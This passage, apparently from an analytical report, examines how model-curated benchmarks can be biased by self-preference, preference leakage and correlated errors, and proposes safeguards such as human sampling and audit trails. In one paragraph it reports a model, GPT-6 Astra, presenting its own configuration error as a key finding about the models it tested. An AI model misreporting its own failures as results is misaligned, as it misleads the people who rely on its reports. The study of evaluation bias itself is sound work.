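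The bias can go in either direction, because a filter makes a test harder for a model if it keeps what the model gets wrong, and easier if it drops what the model can't understand. In the chatbot example, a curating model from Model A's family might have as much trouble with unclear prompts as Model A does, and remove them. One from Model B's family might keep most of them, and Model B would stay ahead. A developer therefore can't correct for the bias just by assuming that a curating model favours models from its own family.

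#### Preference for a model's own work

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over equally good or better work. Awuni and colleagues cite several studies that found it in language models, but those studies looked at models judging finished answers, not choosing test items.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to prefer its own answers. Awuni and colleagues show that simply comparing win rates can mislead. The Qwen judge gave answers from its own family a win rate of 62.0%, compared with an average of 46.0% for the other families. The Yi judge gave its own family 49.7% and the others 50.1%. By this measure, Qwen looks very biased and Yi looks fair.

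But the other judges also gave Qwen's answers a higher win rate (54.4%) than Yi's (42.1%). Qwen and Yi each did 7.6 points better with their own family's judge than with the others, so the two judges were equally biased. Across the four families, this advantage ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. No judge rated its own answers, so the bias was toward other models in the same family.

The advantage remained when Awuni and colleagues accounted for human verdicts on the answers, though two human labellers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.48). Familiarity seems to explain part of the advantage. The judges found text from their own family about twice as predictable, token by token, and adjusting for this reduced the measured family effect by 61%. A curating model deciding which prompts are "natural" or "clear" might favour predictable text for the same reason, but the experiment didn't test that.

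#### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on the output of a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts. They trained copies of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers, then had the three large models judge the students against each other.

Their *preference leakage score* measures how much two judges favor the students they taught. For each student, it takes the percentage by which the win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds the average win rate with both judges, then averages the two students' percentages. If the students are equally good and the judges equally biased, a score of 23.6% means that each student wins about 62% of the time when its own teacher judges, instead of 50%. The table applies the same conversion to other relationships. In the two same-family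 rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the training answers, and other GPT and Gemini models were the judges.

| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score | Win rate for the related student, if equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% | 60% to 61% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% | 54% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% | 51% |

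The size of the effect varied greatly between pairs of judges. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was −0.1% with one student model and 1.7% with the other. The score measures differences between judges, so it can't detect a preference that both share, and these results don't prove that the two judges were fair.

In the experiment closest to curation, the large models chose the better of two existing answers instead of writing the training answers themselves, and the students learned from these choices. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. Choosing data seems to pass on a model's preferences less than writing it does, at least in training. Li and colleagues also found less leakage on questions with a definite answer, such as maths problems, than on subjective ones.

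#### The same wrong answers

Models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

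Coming from the same company raised two models' agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 6.6 on the second. Accuracy mattered more on the first leaderboard, where a model whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher agreed with others about 5.5 points more often. Using a model from another company may therefore reduce the overlap less than a developer hopes, especially if both models are accurate.

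In the one part of this study that concerns curation, Kim and colleagues treated one model's answers as correct and marked the other models against them, which is what happens when a curating model writes a test's answer key. Weaker models scored too high because some of their mistakes matched mistakes in the key. Stronger models scored too low because their correct answers were marked wrong where the key was mistaken. Some models from the same company as the model that wrote the key gained considerably more than others.

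Faulty human answer keys may explain some of the agreement between strong models. Suppose two models miss the official answer to the same 70 of 1,000 questions, and the official answer is wrong for 30 of those 70. If both models give the true answer to those 30 and guess among the three wrong options on the other 40, they will agree on about 43 of the 70, or 62%.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found patterns that would fit this explanation. In a benchmark of over 12,000 questions, all 37 models tested missed the same 160. On one of those questions they all chose the same option, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Someone should check the official answers to those seven questions before counting the models' answers as wrong.

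Faulty answer keys can't explain all of the agreement, though. On the larger leaderboard, every pair of models agreed more often than chance, including weak models whose mistakes far outnumber the likely errors in an answer key. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would share some mistakes too.

The evidence that models share errors is strong, and the family effect is real but often small. The filtering and answer-key experiments show directly that shared errors can distort a test. The work on self-preference and preference leakage concerns scoring, so it is only suggestive here. BELLS-O hints that Claude Haiku favoured prompts that suit Claude models, but this is a single observation from a small set.

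### Whether ordinary checks would reveal the problem

Most teams check curated data by reading some of it. In the chatbot example, a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the 7,400 remaining prompts, because the problem lies in the 2,600 that are missing. The human review in BELLS-O had much the same limitation.

Error bars would not reveal the mistake either. With 7,400 prompts, the margin of error on Model A's two-point lead is about 1.3 points, even if the two models' results are treated as unrelated, so the lead is statistically significant. A larger curated test would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

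Asking the model to be fair seems no better. Li and colleagues collected pairs of answers that people had already judged, in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model than the other one. The difference was 17.8 points with the original instructions and 18.3 with instructions changed to reduce the bias. It fell to 7.3 only when they adjusted the verdicts using a separate set of examples.

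The judges might favour a related model without recognising its answers. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a study of models that screen job applicants, describes earlier work in which models that were better at recognising their own writing also preferred it more. But when Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their students' answers, the judges did about as well as guessing or worse. The answers did contain detectable traces of their source, since a small classifier trained for the job could tell which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time.

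A model that runs the whole evaluation can also report its own error as a result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks from the work of their research group, Epoch AI. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the response length limit too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, and a reader who saw only the write-up could easily have believed it.

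The objection to this premise is that better checks exist and most take little effort. In the chatbot example, a person who read 50 of the discarded prompts would probably see the problem within minutes. The premise is true of what teams often do, but they could use these better checks.

### Compared with human curators

People also curate badly. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench from which people had removed broken tasks, but later found serious faults in many of the remaining tasks and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. According to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), OpenAI withdrew that recommendation five months later, after an audit in which five engineers reviewed each suspect task found that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

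Experts often disagree with one another, too. When pairs of reviewers in Bean and colleagues' study read the same paper, their average kappa was 0.52, which on a yes-or-no question would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. Awuni and colleagues had three graduate-level researchers as labellers but had to exclude one for poor quality. The other two agreed on two-thirds of the items.

People get tired as well, and some collections are too large for them to read. At 100 items an hour, the Google survey analyst's rate, one person would need about a year of full-time work to read the 200,000 prompts that BenchBuilder chose from. This is a good reason to use a model on the initial pool but a weaker reason to leave the final test unread, since one person could read Arena-Hard's 500 prompts in five hours at the same rate.

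Human errors can also be systematic if all the curators come from one country or profession. Unlike a language model, though, a human curator can't belong to the same model family as one of the models under test. A team of people may also make more varied mistakes than one model that applies the same rule to every item.

A model's errors are easier to study than people's. A developer can run the same model on the same items with a different instruction, measure what changed, and correct all 10,000 labels overnight. No team of people could repeat its work so exactly. But this advantage lasts only while the model is available. Li and colleagues had to use Gemini 2.0 in one of their later experiments because Gemini 1.5 had been withdrawn.

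None of the studies has people and models curate separate versions of the same test and then checks which version better predicts performance in real use. Without such a comparison, the argument is a reason to check automated curation, but not to reject it.

### Safeguards

People can detect errors of any origin by labeling a random sample, including errors that all language models share. The developer has to draw the sample from the whole pool, not just from the items that were kept. In the chatbot example, about 92% of a sample of discarded prompts would be unclear ones, and people could judge how many of those a chatbot should be able to handle. In Bean and colleagues' review, someone who read 200 of the 1,667 articles that GPT-4o mini rejected would have found about 11 eligible ones, if the estimate of 90 eligible articles among those rejected is right. But a random sample gives little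 information about rare categories, and its value depends on how well people label it.

A second curating model from another developer can detect errors peculiar to the first. How many it detects depends on how much the errors overlap. Suppose each model wrongly drops 10% of good prompts. If their errors are independent, they will both drop only 1% of good prompts, so the second model will keep 90% of those that the first wrongly dropped. If their errors have a correlation ρ, the share that both drop is

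0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

With ρ at 0.6, that is 6.4%, and the second model exposes only 36% of the first one's mistakes. A developer can estimate the overlap in errors from the human-labelled sample and use that estimate to choose the second model, which is safer than assuming that a different company's model makes different errors.

Comparing scores before and after curation shows whether the selection affected the ranking. For this, it is enough to test the models on a random sample of the discarded items. In the example, Model A would answer about 53% of the discarded prompts well and Model B about 71%. With a sample of 400, that gap would be far too large to be due to chance. The test should include models from the curator's family and from several others, since a change that helps or hurts only models from the curator's family is a warning sign. But the comparison can't show which score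 is more valid, because the ranking should change if the discarded items were broken.

Publishing the instructions and the discarded items lets outsiders look for problems the developer didn't think of, as they did with Soofi S's training data. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with an "audit trail" that includes the results of manual reviews, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI published its finding about SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores.

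Published test items can end up in training data. A developer can immediately publish the instructions and the number of items dropped for each reason, let a few outside reviewers see the items in confidence, and release the rest when it retires the test. For a company's private benchmark, an outside reviewer may be the only person without a stake in the score who sees what the curating model removed.
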